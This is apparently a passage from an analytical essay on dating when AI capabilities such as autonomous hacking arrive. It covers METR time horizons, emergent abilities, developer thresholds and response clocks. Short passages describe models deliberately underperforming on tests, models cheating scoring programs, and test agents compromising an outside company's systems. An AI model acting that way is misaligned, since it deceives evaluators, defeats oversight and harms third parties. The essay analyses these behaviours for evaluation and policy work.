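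The two uses are hard to separate. Bochner and colleagues recommend the target both as a performance measure and as a way to improve health systems. In Thailand, an interviewee saw a chance to introduce it to the provincial authorities as an indicator. SEP-1 began as a reporting requirement and now affects payments. The Pandemic Fund has avoided some of this pressure. According to Watakulsin and colleagues, one of its core indicators counts the countries that apply the 7-1-7 approach. A country can therefore satisfy that indicator while honestly reporting that it missed the target.

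A ministry could let local teams choose dates for their own reviews and have outside assessors separately date a random sample for any public comparison. The larger sepsis study similarly recommends a dedicated team of abstractors to reduce variation. Outside assessors would cost money and know less about local conditions, but they would apply the rules the same way everywhere and have no stake in the result. The ministry could also compare their dates with the local ones to see how often they disagree and whether the local dates tend to give shorter delays.

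## Dating an AI capability that rises gradually

To date when an AI system became able to do something dangerous, such as breaking into a company's network without help, people first have to decide what "able" means. This differs from dating an outbreak, where people may disagree about which patients to include but the patients exist. One model may manage the break-in once in 20 attempts, a later one half the time, and a third almost always. No day in that history is clearly the first on which AI was able to do it, so somebody has to choose the success rate that counts, as health offices choose a level for malaria.

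### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind of progress is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, so it reflects how hard the task is, not how long the AI works on it.

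According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the procedure works like this:

1. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock, and METR averages the successful times.
2. METR gives the AI model a set of tools and runs it six times on each task.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
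4. It reads off the task length at which the curve passes 50%, or 80% for a stricter horizon.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, α is higher for more capable models, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

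METR's first estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on the forum LessWrong, were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. With *t* in minutes, these two points give α ≈ 4.0 and β ≈ 0.56, and the rest of the curve follows:

| Time a human needs | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
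| 8 hours | 26% |
| 34 hours | 10% |

### The error ranges in days

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision, estimates that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a 95% range of 107 to 161 days. The formula for the days between two thresholds, *T* × log₂(*k*), can also convert an error range for a model's time horizon into days of progress, where *T* is this doubling time and *k* is the top of the range divided by the bottom.

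The first four rows below come from the January revision. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and those for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% range | Width of the range in days of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 226 |
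| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | 189 |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 267 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 275 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 477 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 353 |

Public models could have passed eight hours as early as August 2025 or later than February 2026. By the central estimates, the first to do so was Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But eight hours is within the range for both models and at the top of the range for GPT-5.

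The ranges for the newest models in the table are wide because METR had few tasks hard enough for them. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took humans 16 hours or more, and METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other times were estimates.

METR's ranges overstate how much assessors who use the same tasks would disagree. The ranges show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and assessors don't have to change the tasks. When METR changed some of its tasks in January, going from 170 to 228, most horizons stayed within their old ranges.

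Changing METR's test tasks changed the date on which a model first passed a two-hour time horizon. On the old tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138, so GPT-5 was the first model past two hours. On the new tasks, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes, which makes it the first. METR added o3 to its chart on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 6 August, so the crossing date moved 112 days earlier, although neither model had changed. An assessor who fixes a threshold in advance therefore has to fix the tasks too.

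The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data on 29 November and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But if the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. At a doubling time of 131 days, that would move the date each level was reached by 157 days, earlier or later. So METR's chart is better evidence of how fast the capability grows than of when it passed any particular level.

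Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with short tasks. For AI systems, tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard, so a model's horizon can rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less real improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. With a curve that allows for this, the horizons of some older models fall outside METR's 95% ranges. An assessor should be wary of putting a threshold in that 2-to-30-minute range, because a small change in the model or the method moves the crossing a long way.

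*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on 20 November, from a new task set that includes much longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about five working days, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A doubling time of about 110 days would make the figures in the last column of the table about a sixth smaller. But most of the human completion times in the new set are estimates, so it is still hardest to say when models reached the longest horizons.

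### From 50% to 80% reliability

Half the time is a low standard for most work, and a stricter one delays the crossing. In the equation for the curve, setting *p* to 80% makes the left side 1.39 instead of zero. The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon. If β stays the same from one model to the next, models reach a given task length at 80% reliability later than at 50%, by

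*T* × 1.39/β days

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the gap between the two horizons is large. GPT-5's figures are above, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's earlier figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Delay if horizons double every 110 days | Delay if they double every 131 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
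| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 161 days | 191 days |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 270 days | 322 days |

Real models show the same kind of delay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do 25-minute tasks more than half the time when METR added it to the chart on 4 April 2025. No model on the chart could do them 80% of the time until GPT-5, four months later. The true gap is probably longer, since an earlier model may have been able to do them half the time.

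The right level of reliability depends on the danger. A company that lets an AI system run its payments needs it to work nearly every time, but an attacker who can try 20 times needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, the attacker has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. On GPT-5's curve, the 10% horizon is 34 hours, about 15 times the 50% horizon. For such an attacker, the capability would arrive about 500 days before the date on METR's chart.

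That figure is too high, however, because repeated attempts at a task are far from independent. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an AI's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent. An attacker who fails at a task will therefore often fail again, so the attacker's date is still earlier than the 50% date, but by less than 500 days.

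### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of them, which is rarely true of office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google.

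Those factors equal 5.0 and 5.4 doublings. If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, models would manage a given task length in real work about a year and a half after they managed it on the benchmark. Naam finds that the horizon on real work at OpenAI is growing more slowly, which would make the wait longer. The comparison is rough, since the benchmark horizons are extrapolations and employees may sometimes have set tasks that no one could do as asked. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat a benchmark date as the date when a model could do a messy job for an employer.

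For dangerous tasks, the better date depends on whether success is easy to check. An attacker knows at once whether a break-in worked and can try again, as on a benchmark. Planning a long fraud against a suspicious victim is more like office work, where success is harder to check.

When people have to judge whether a model has succeeded, the date a capability arrived depends on the standard they apply. METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own researchers could use, and human staff scored the results. Faisal reports that every model was "clearly below the bar" a year ago and that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar", but METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use. The capability may have arrived in 2026 if a borderline score is enough, but it has not arrived if the designs must be usable.

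### The dispute over sudden abilities

Dating would be much easier if abilities appeared suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported that some do. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some tasks, scores were no better than guessing until models reached a certain size, then rose well above that level.

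In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their finding that all-or-nothing scores, such as whether the whole answer is exactly right, jump sharply, while finer measures of the same models improve smoothly.

Suppose a task has ten steps, a model gets each step right with probability *s*, and the answer counts only if every step is right. The model then passes with probability *s*¹⁰.

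| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The second column stays near zero until the model gets 80% of steps right, then rises steeply, even though the first column shows that the model was improving all along.

In reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some jumps remain under smooth scoring. It compares models by their loss, which measures how badly they predict the text they train on, and finds that certain abilities appear only once the loss falls below a particular level. It also argues that smooth scores can improve even when a model has learned nothing useful.

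The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's stated probabilities, illustrates the objection. On multiple-choice questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always gives the first option 70% and the others 10% each has an average Brier score of 1.02. If it switches to giving every option 25%, its score improves to 0.75, but it is still guessing. Anyone who used a smooth curve of such improvements to date an ability would be assigning a start date to one the model doesn't have.

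Researchers in 2025 paid more attention to what a score means. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if a finer score shows steady growth. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reviews both sides and concludes that the form of the metric can't settle the matter alone, because how a score relates to mastering the task also matters.

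Both kinds of score are useful for dating a danger. If an attack fails unless all ten steps work, harm becomes likely when the all-or-nothing score rises, so that score is the better threshold. The step-by-step score rises long before the attack succeeds, so it gives the better first signal.

The 2026 reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian suggests how sudden and gradual progress can coexist. METR scores each run as a success or a failure, and most models either always solve a given task or never do. A new model can therefore always solve a task that earlier models never solved, while the average over 228 tasks rises smoothly. An assessor may find a clear first model if the danger is a single well-defined task, but will find only a trend if it is a broad skill such as hacking.

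### Capabilities that predate their measurement

A test result above the threshold shows that the model could do the task by the test date. The capability may already have existed for months, for reasons that have little to do with the model's training.

Better prompting, tools or spending can raise the score of an unchanged model. In January 2026, METR reported a test of this from its switch to new evaluation software. On the same tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new, while GPT-4o had 9.2 and 6.0 minutes. Both models scored significantly higher with the old software, probably because its prompts and tools suited them better. At the rate horizons have grown since 2023, these differences equal about 35 and 80 days of growth.

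The effect was small compared with the error ranges, and it almost vanished on the larger set of tasks. But METR was comparing two competent set-ups of its own, and users who spend months improving the tools around a model may get more out of it. METR also checks whether each model had enough tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, because a model that runs out in the middle of a task fails even if it could have finished with more.

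Laboratories also hold models that the public can't test. METR evaluates some of these, but it publishes a time horizon only once the model is public, so the publication date can be later than the date METR learned the result. Public models can also go unmeasured. After its 8 May 2026 update, METR's page still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as having no time horizon.

The clearest recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access to study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could share its main conclusions on risk, but outsiders can't use the redacted evidence to date the start of the speed-up. That same week, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for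 dramatic acceleration. After reading the public version of METR's report, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had probably already crossed that threshold.

Models may also recognise that they are being tested and do worse on purpose. Suppose a model could complete 16-hour tasks but deliberately scores eight hours. Assessors would then date the 16-hour crossing to a later model, about four months too late, which is the time one doubling takes. They could find the mistake by checking what people had done with the model in ordinary use, where it had no reason to hold back.

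A model that cheats by tricking the scoring program appears to have an ability it lacks, which makes the crossing date too early. METR searches its runs for cheating and has people review suspicious ones. It has no equally direct way to find deliberate failures, which make the date too late, because they can look like ordinary failures.

### When a capability becomes cheap or downloadable

The first model with a dangerous capability may be too expensive for most people who would misuse it. Falling prices therefore create a second date, when the capability becomes cheap. If one success costs *C* at first, the people of concern can pay *A*, and prices fall by a factor of *f* every year, the wait is

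log(*C*/*A*) / log(*f*) years

If a success first costs $5,000 and prices fall tenfold a year, someone with a budget of $50 has to wait two years. If prices fall only fivefold a year, the wait is nearly three years. Better reliability also shortens the wait, because the cost of a success is roughly the cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it works. If a model always fails at a task, a larger budget doesn't help.

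A third date is when the capability appears in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Until then, the developer can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but afterwards nobody can withdraw the capability. The best open-weight models have usually been some months behind the best closed ones, so this date often comes well before the capability is cheap.

Suppose a closed model first passes a threshold on 1 March 2026, an open-weight model passes it on 1 September 2026, and the price reaches $50 on 1 March 2028. Suppose also that a government restricts the sale of certain laboratory supplies on 1 October 2026.

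| Starting date | What changes on that date | Time to the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | The capability exists | 7 months |
| 1 September 2026 | Anyone with suitable hardware can download it | 1 month |
| 1 March 2028 | People with $50 can use it | 17 months early |

For a well-funded hostile state, the first row gives the relevant delay. For a lone attacker whom a developer would have blocked, the second row is more relevant, or the third if the attacker is also poor. A report that gave only one of these delays would mislead most of its readers.

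METR's chart could help date when a capability became openly available, because it has included open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. But the lag between two models would be uncertain by months, since both models' time horizons have wide error ranges. The lag in general software tasks may also differ from the lag in a particular dangerous skill.

### Old models and stored samples

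If an old model is re-tested with better tools and passes a dangerous-capability test it once failed, the estimated date of the threshold crossing moves earlier. This is similar to re-testing a stored blood sample. In Ituri, for example, a second laboratory identified the Bundibugyo virus that the standard test had missed.

Dating a capability by retesting old models works only if someone has kept them. In its January revision, METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some of the others because they were no longer publicly available, and some of the oldest because testing them would have required substantial changes to the tools. Developers could keep the weights of every major model they retire and let assessors test them. Open-weight models are easier to retest because anyone may have a copy.

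A positive test on a stored blood sample shows that the virus was there when the sample was drawn, but a model's success on a later test can depend on tools that nobody had when the model was released. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, someone invents a better way to run it in June, and a re-test in December shows that the two together can break into a network. If the clock is for a capability that people could use, it should start in June, because nobody had both the model and the method before then. It should start in January only if the necessary tools already existed and the evaluators had failed to use them. Assessors should record the tools and budget for each re-test, and the date each tool became available.

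Even with every model in storage, investigators would find no equivalent of Mubende's first patient, who existed although nobody ever identified them. For a broad capability, perfect records would list many models, each slightly better than the last, with success rates for thousands of tasks. Investigators could use that list to find the first model that passed a chosen level under chosen conditions. To date the capability this way, assessors need to have agreed on the tasks, reliability, tools and budget, preferably before they know which model their choice will single out.

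## Which date should start the response to an AI capability

The ability of AI systems to find and exploit software flaws with little human help is a good case for comparing starting dates, because developers and a government institute published dated results on it throughout 2025 and 2026.

### Software flaws in 2025 and 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In its "capture the flag" challenges, a model must break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that in 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete them.

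Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that the scores of OpenAI's models on similar challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. In the November model's system card, which presents the model's test results, OpenAI predicted that models would soon cross its "High" threshold for cybersecurity.

By then, attackers were already using AI. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic reported that November that the group had targeted about thirty organisations, using Claude for most of the work, and had broken into a few.

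OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High cyber capability as removing existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. A model can do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could use. OpenAI was not certain that the model could do either, but treated it as having High capability and introduced new safeguards the same day. It monitored conversations for dangerous requests, tracked risky accounts, and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity.

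Two months later the developer Anthropic had firmer evidence. On 7 April it announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found nearly all of them without human guidance and worked out how to exploit many. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that would use the model for defence.

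The table counts from each of these dates to OpenAI's safeguards of 5 February. Where only the month is known, it gives a range.

| Starting date | When | Delay to the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| First signal: a model completes an expert-level AISI challenge | April 2025 at the earliest | Up to 310 days |
| Misuse: Anthropic detects the espionage campaign | Mid-September 2025 | About 143 days |
| Forecast: OpenAI expects models to cross High soon | November 2025 | 67 to 96 days |
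| Threshold crossing: a model passes all three of OpenAI's tests for High | By 5 February 2026 | 0 days or more |
| Precaution: OpenAI cannot rule out High | Announced 5 February 2026 | 0 days |
| Confirmation: Anthropic reports the ability in Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | −61 days |
| Confirmation: OpenAI judges that a model meets its higher "Critical" threshold | 1 September 2026 | −208 days |

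The true origin has no row, because a broad capability has no clear first day.

### Which of these delays were slow responses

Most of the spread in the table comes from the choice of start date. In April 2025 a model sometimes solved an expert-level practice challenge. That was a good reason to start designing safeguards, but a weak reason to check users' identities. Four months later GPT-5 still failed almost three-quarters of OpenAI's challenges, so it would be unfair to call the whole 310 days a slow response.

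The delays of zero are no better as evidence of speed. OpenAI announced its finding and its safeguards together, so the public delay would have been zero even if the company had known the test results for weeks. OpenAI says the safeguards took months of work, so it must have started on them well before the announcement. The zeros do show that this model did not reach the public without the safeguards.

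The misuse row is the only one in which people were already being harmed. However, the attackers used Anthropic's model, so OpenAI's safeguards could not have stopped them, and it is fairer to count the days to Anthropic's own response. Anthropic says it banned the accounts involved and notified the affected organisations over the ten days after it detected the campaign. A response clock works for an individual attack much as it does for an outbreak, because someone notices the attack on a particular day, even if the capability behind it has no clear start.

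The confirmation date depends on whose statement counts. On the day of the February release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits" High, while the company wrote that it had no definitive evidence that it did, according to Fortune (2026). If Altman's post counts as confirmation, the delay is zero instead of −61 or −208 days.

The date of the response can also be ambiguous. OpenAI's February safeguards covered a coding model. Its first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cyber capability, GPT-5.4 Thinking, came out in March, and using that release as the response date adds about a month to every row.

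Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview comes closer to a measurable response time. The company gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February, 42 days before the announcement on 7 April. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that the published assessment drew on roughly a month of testing. But many partners had been using the model for several weeks by the time of the announcement, so defensive work began well before then. An assessor who wants to know how fast defenders got help should stop the clock when the first partner got access, a date Anthropic has not given precisely.

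### A crossing that may depend on three attempts

OpenAI's threshold crossing in February looks like the firmest date in the table, because the company had set pass marks for its tests. It used three:

- difficult capture-the-flag challenges, to test whether a model can find and exploit flaws;
- CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications, to test whether it does so consistently;
- simulated networks, to test whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish.

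OpenAI treats passing all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for High, so the tests can only rule High out. If passing them really is necessary, the date of the first model to pass all three is the earliest possible date for the crossing.

GPT-5.2-Codex came out in mid-December 2025, about seven weeks before the next model in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI judged GPT-5.2-Codex very capable in cybersecurity but below High, because it was not consistent enough. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about three attempts out of 102 (34 challenges, run three times each). If the finding on consistency rested on this test alone, three more successes might have made the date of reaching High seven weeks earlier. GPT-5.2-Codex would then have been available for those seven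 weeks without the safeguards for High, which would count as a slow response.

Tests on simulated networks show clearer differences between the models, but other tests give conflicting results. Irregular, a security company, tested the new model for OpenAI and compared it with two earlier ones.

| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated networks | 7 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
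| Irregular: network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: finding and exploiting flaws | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular: avoiding detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

If OpenAI had set its threshold at 80% on Irregular's test of finding and exploiting flaws, GPT-5.2 Thinking would have crossed it, but the newer GPT-5.3-Codex would not have. Part of the difference may come from Irregular running GPT-5.3-Codex with different software tools. GPT-5.3-Codex also solved none of the challenges in Irregular's separate test of long operations under realistic constraints.

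Chance also affects the score. A model passes one of OpenAI's simulated networks if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. A model that succeeds 4% of the time has a 48% chance of passing, so the same model could get a different score if the tests were repeated.

A more demanding threshold gives a clearer date in this case. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues tested how often models could turn a known flaw into a working attack in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026). In a set of 898 flaws, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, did so in 15. In a set of 41 flaws in browser software, Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 21 cases. No other model did so with the standard tools.

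The success rate in the larger set rose about tenfold in two months, from 1.7% to 17.5%. An assessor who set the threshold at 1.5% and one who set it at 15% would therefore date the crossing only about two months apart. If growth was steady, the rate doubled about every 18 days, which is closer to the pace of an Ebola outbreak than to the slow trend in METR's chart. This is one jump between two models from the same company, so it is weak evidence about the next one. But it suggests that a response clock can work for a capability that arrives in a large step.

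AISI's results for Mythos Preview also narrow the date of the crossing to April or May. In April it became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that by mid-May a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete. The crossing was in April if one success is enough, and in May if the model must succeed at least half the time. Both dates apply to weakly defended networks, because the simulations had no active defenders. AISI could not say whether the April version would succeed against well-defended systems.

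### Acting before anyone is sure

OpenAI's decision in February followed a practice that Anthropic had used nine months earlier for weapons risks. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, although it had not determined that the model needed those safeguards. The standard required stronger protection against helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and against theft of the model.

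The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force at the time allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic could therefore have to start the response because it had not shown that a model was safe enough, even without proof that the model was dangerous. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had already started preparing the stricter safeguards for future models, even though its latest one, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them.

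This rule resembles the 7-1-7 target's rule for suspected cases, but a clinician suspects Ebola because of a patient's symptoms, whereas a developer fails to rule out a capability because its tests are not reassuring enough. A developer with no tests could never rule anything out, so the rule gives it a reason to build good ones. The danger is that a test will underrate the model and lead the developer to rule out a capability the model has.

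OpenAI's Astra model, released in September 2026, shows how far apart suspicion and confirmation can be. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers models that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a goal. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work with the model that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

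Over the following weeks OpenAI collected more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark, but it might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Experts also tested the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and worked out how to exploit them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that the model met the threshold. Two days later OpenAI released it with stronger protections, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

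| Starting date | Delay to the pause, 7 August | Delay to the release with protections, 3 September |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cannot rule out Critical, 6 August | 1 day | 28 days |
| OpenAI announces that Astra meets Critical, 1 September | −25 days | 2 days |

The 26 days between the two findings were mostly spent waiting for evidence. A company that waited for confirmation could have let its staff use the model under the old controls for those 26 days and still reported a response time of zero. Internal use can also do harm. In an earlier incident at OpenAI, which did not involve Astra, AI agents taking a hacking test compromised the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face.

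Starting the response at the earlier date can hinder legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that its ASL-3 safeguards may block some legitimate questions, and OpenAI expected the safeguards for Astra to slow some defensive security work. This disruption is easier to accept when the developer can reverse the decision. Anthropic, for example, reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 safeguards if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

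A larger problem is that, as models reach the top of the available tests, developers may be unable to rule out a capability for any new model. "Cannot rule out" would then no longer distinguish one model from the next. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. It partly addressed this by publishing a report on sabotage risk for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. That duty depends on comparing models, so nobody has to determine first when the threshold was crossed.

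### Deadlines that start with the developer's own finding

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, differs from the policy behind the ASL-3 decision. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow those recommendations if other companies do not.

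Its table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It has no threshold for cybersecurity, so it can't be used to set a starting date for software flaws. When Anthropic announced in June 2026 that models like Mythos "have reached a threshold" at which they present significant risks, outsiders could not check the statement against that table.

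The policy does set a deadline for other risks. If Anthropic determines that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Some laws also limit how long an AI developer may take, but they count from other dates.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit |
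|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | 30 days to publish an analysis |
| California's SB 53 | A developer discovers a critical safety incident | 15 days to report it to the state |
| The EU's AI Act | A general-purpose model meets the law's condition for systemic risk, or the developer learns that it will | 2 weeks to notify the European Commission |

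All three deadlines apply to reporting, so a developer could meet them without making a model any safer. They are most similar to the one-day limit for notification in the 7-1-7 target.

Anthropic's clock, like any that starts at confirmation, doesn't count the time before the finding. Suppose staff see worrying test results on 1 March, a committee makes the determination on 1 May, and the company publishes its analysis on 31 May. The company has met the 30-day limit, but 91 days have passed since the results. A company that wanted more time could schedule the committee later.

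Anthropic's policy partly remedies this through its rules for the risk reports that the company publishes every three to six months. The reports must cover any internal model that the company is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research. That use is easier to check than whether a model's risks are "significantly" greater. A simple improvement would be to publish each determination with the date of the first test result that led to it, so that readers could calculate both delays.

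The testing schedule can also delay the start of the clock. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months, and the company lengthened this to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed tests. If a model crosses a capability threshold between scheduled tests, the crossing could go unnoticed for up to six months, and a clock that starts with the test result would not count that time.

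### Starting the clock with a forecast

A more basic objection is that nobody should measure response time for a trend that everyone could foresee. OpenAI published its first thresholds in December 2023, long before its models approached them, and AISI watched models' hacking skills improve for years. Safeguards take months to build. If the clock starts when a model crosses the threshold, a developer that has prepared nothing is already late on day 0, and its response time can't show that it should have started earlier.

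Supporters of clocks can reply that the clock could start on the date of a forecast. OpenAI's prediction, made in November 2025, came 67 to 96 days before it released a model that it treated as High. Its safeguards were ready for that release, so by this clock it used the time well. If they had not been ready, it would have been hard for OpenAI to argue that a capability it had forecast took it by surprise.

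People outside the AI companies may need a forecast even more, since they can't see the internal tests. On 22 May 2026, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would become widely available within 6 to 12 months, or between 22 November 2026 and 22 May 2027. Suppose a hospital group needs nine months to replace its old software. If it starts on the day of the forecast, it will finish on 22 February 2027, three months after the earliest predicted date and three months before the latest. If it waits until such models are widely available, it will finish nine months too late.

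Forecasters also have to define what they are predicting. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that blocked hacking tasks, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small number of trusted partners, without those safeguards. In October the company opened a wider programme for qualifying security professionals. The forecast came true early if a model with blocked abilities counts as widely available, but a hospital mainly needs to know whether attackers can use those abilities.

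Forecasts also change. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the new trend predicted. A dangerous capability three doublings away would be 24 months off under the first estimate and about 14 months off under the second.

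The clock should start on the day someone publishes a forecast, and the date the forecast gives should be the deadline. If the forecast changes, the deadline moves but the start date stays the same. A developer that learns in February that it has ten months less than it thought should speed up its work. Assessors can then report how long the developer had, when its safeguards were ready, and how much warning it lost through the revision.

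The two-week clock in the EU's AI Act can already start this way, when a developer learns that a model will meet the condition. The law presumes that a model meets it once the computing power used for training passes a fixed amount. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so they can usually predict well when a model will pass that amount. Capabilities are harder to predict. Anthropic's first policy required a safety buffer so that tests would give a warning before a model reached a threshold, but in October 2024 the company reported that its techniques could not confidently predict the size of such a buffer.

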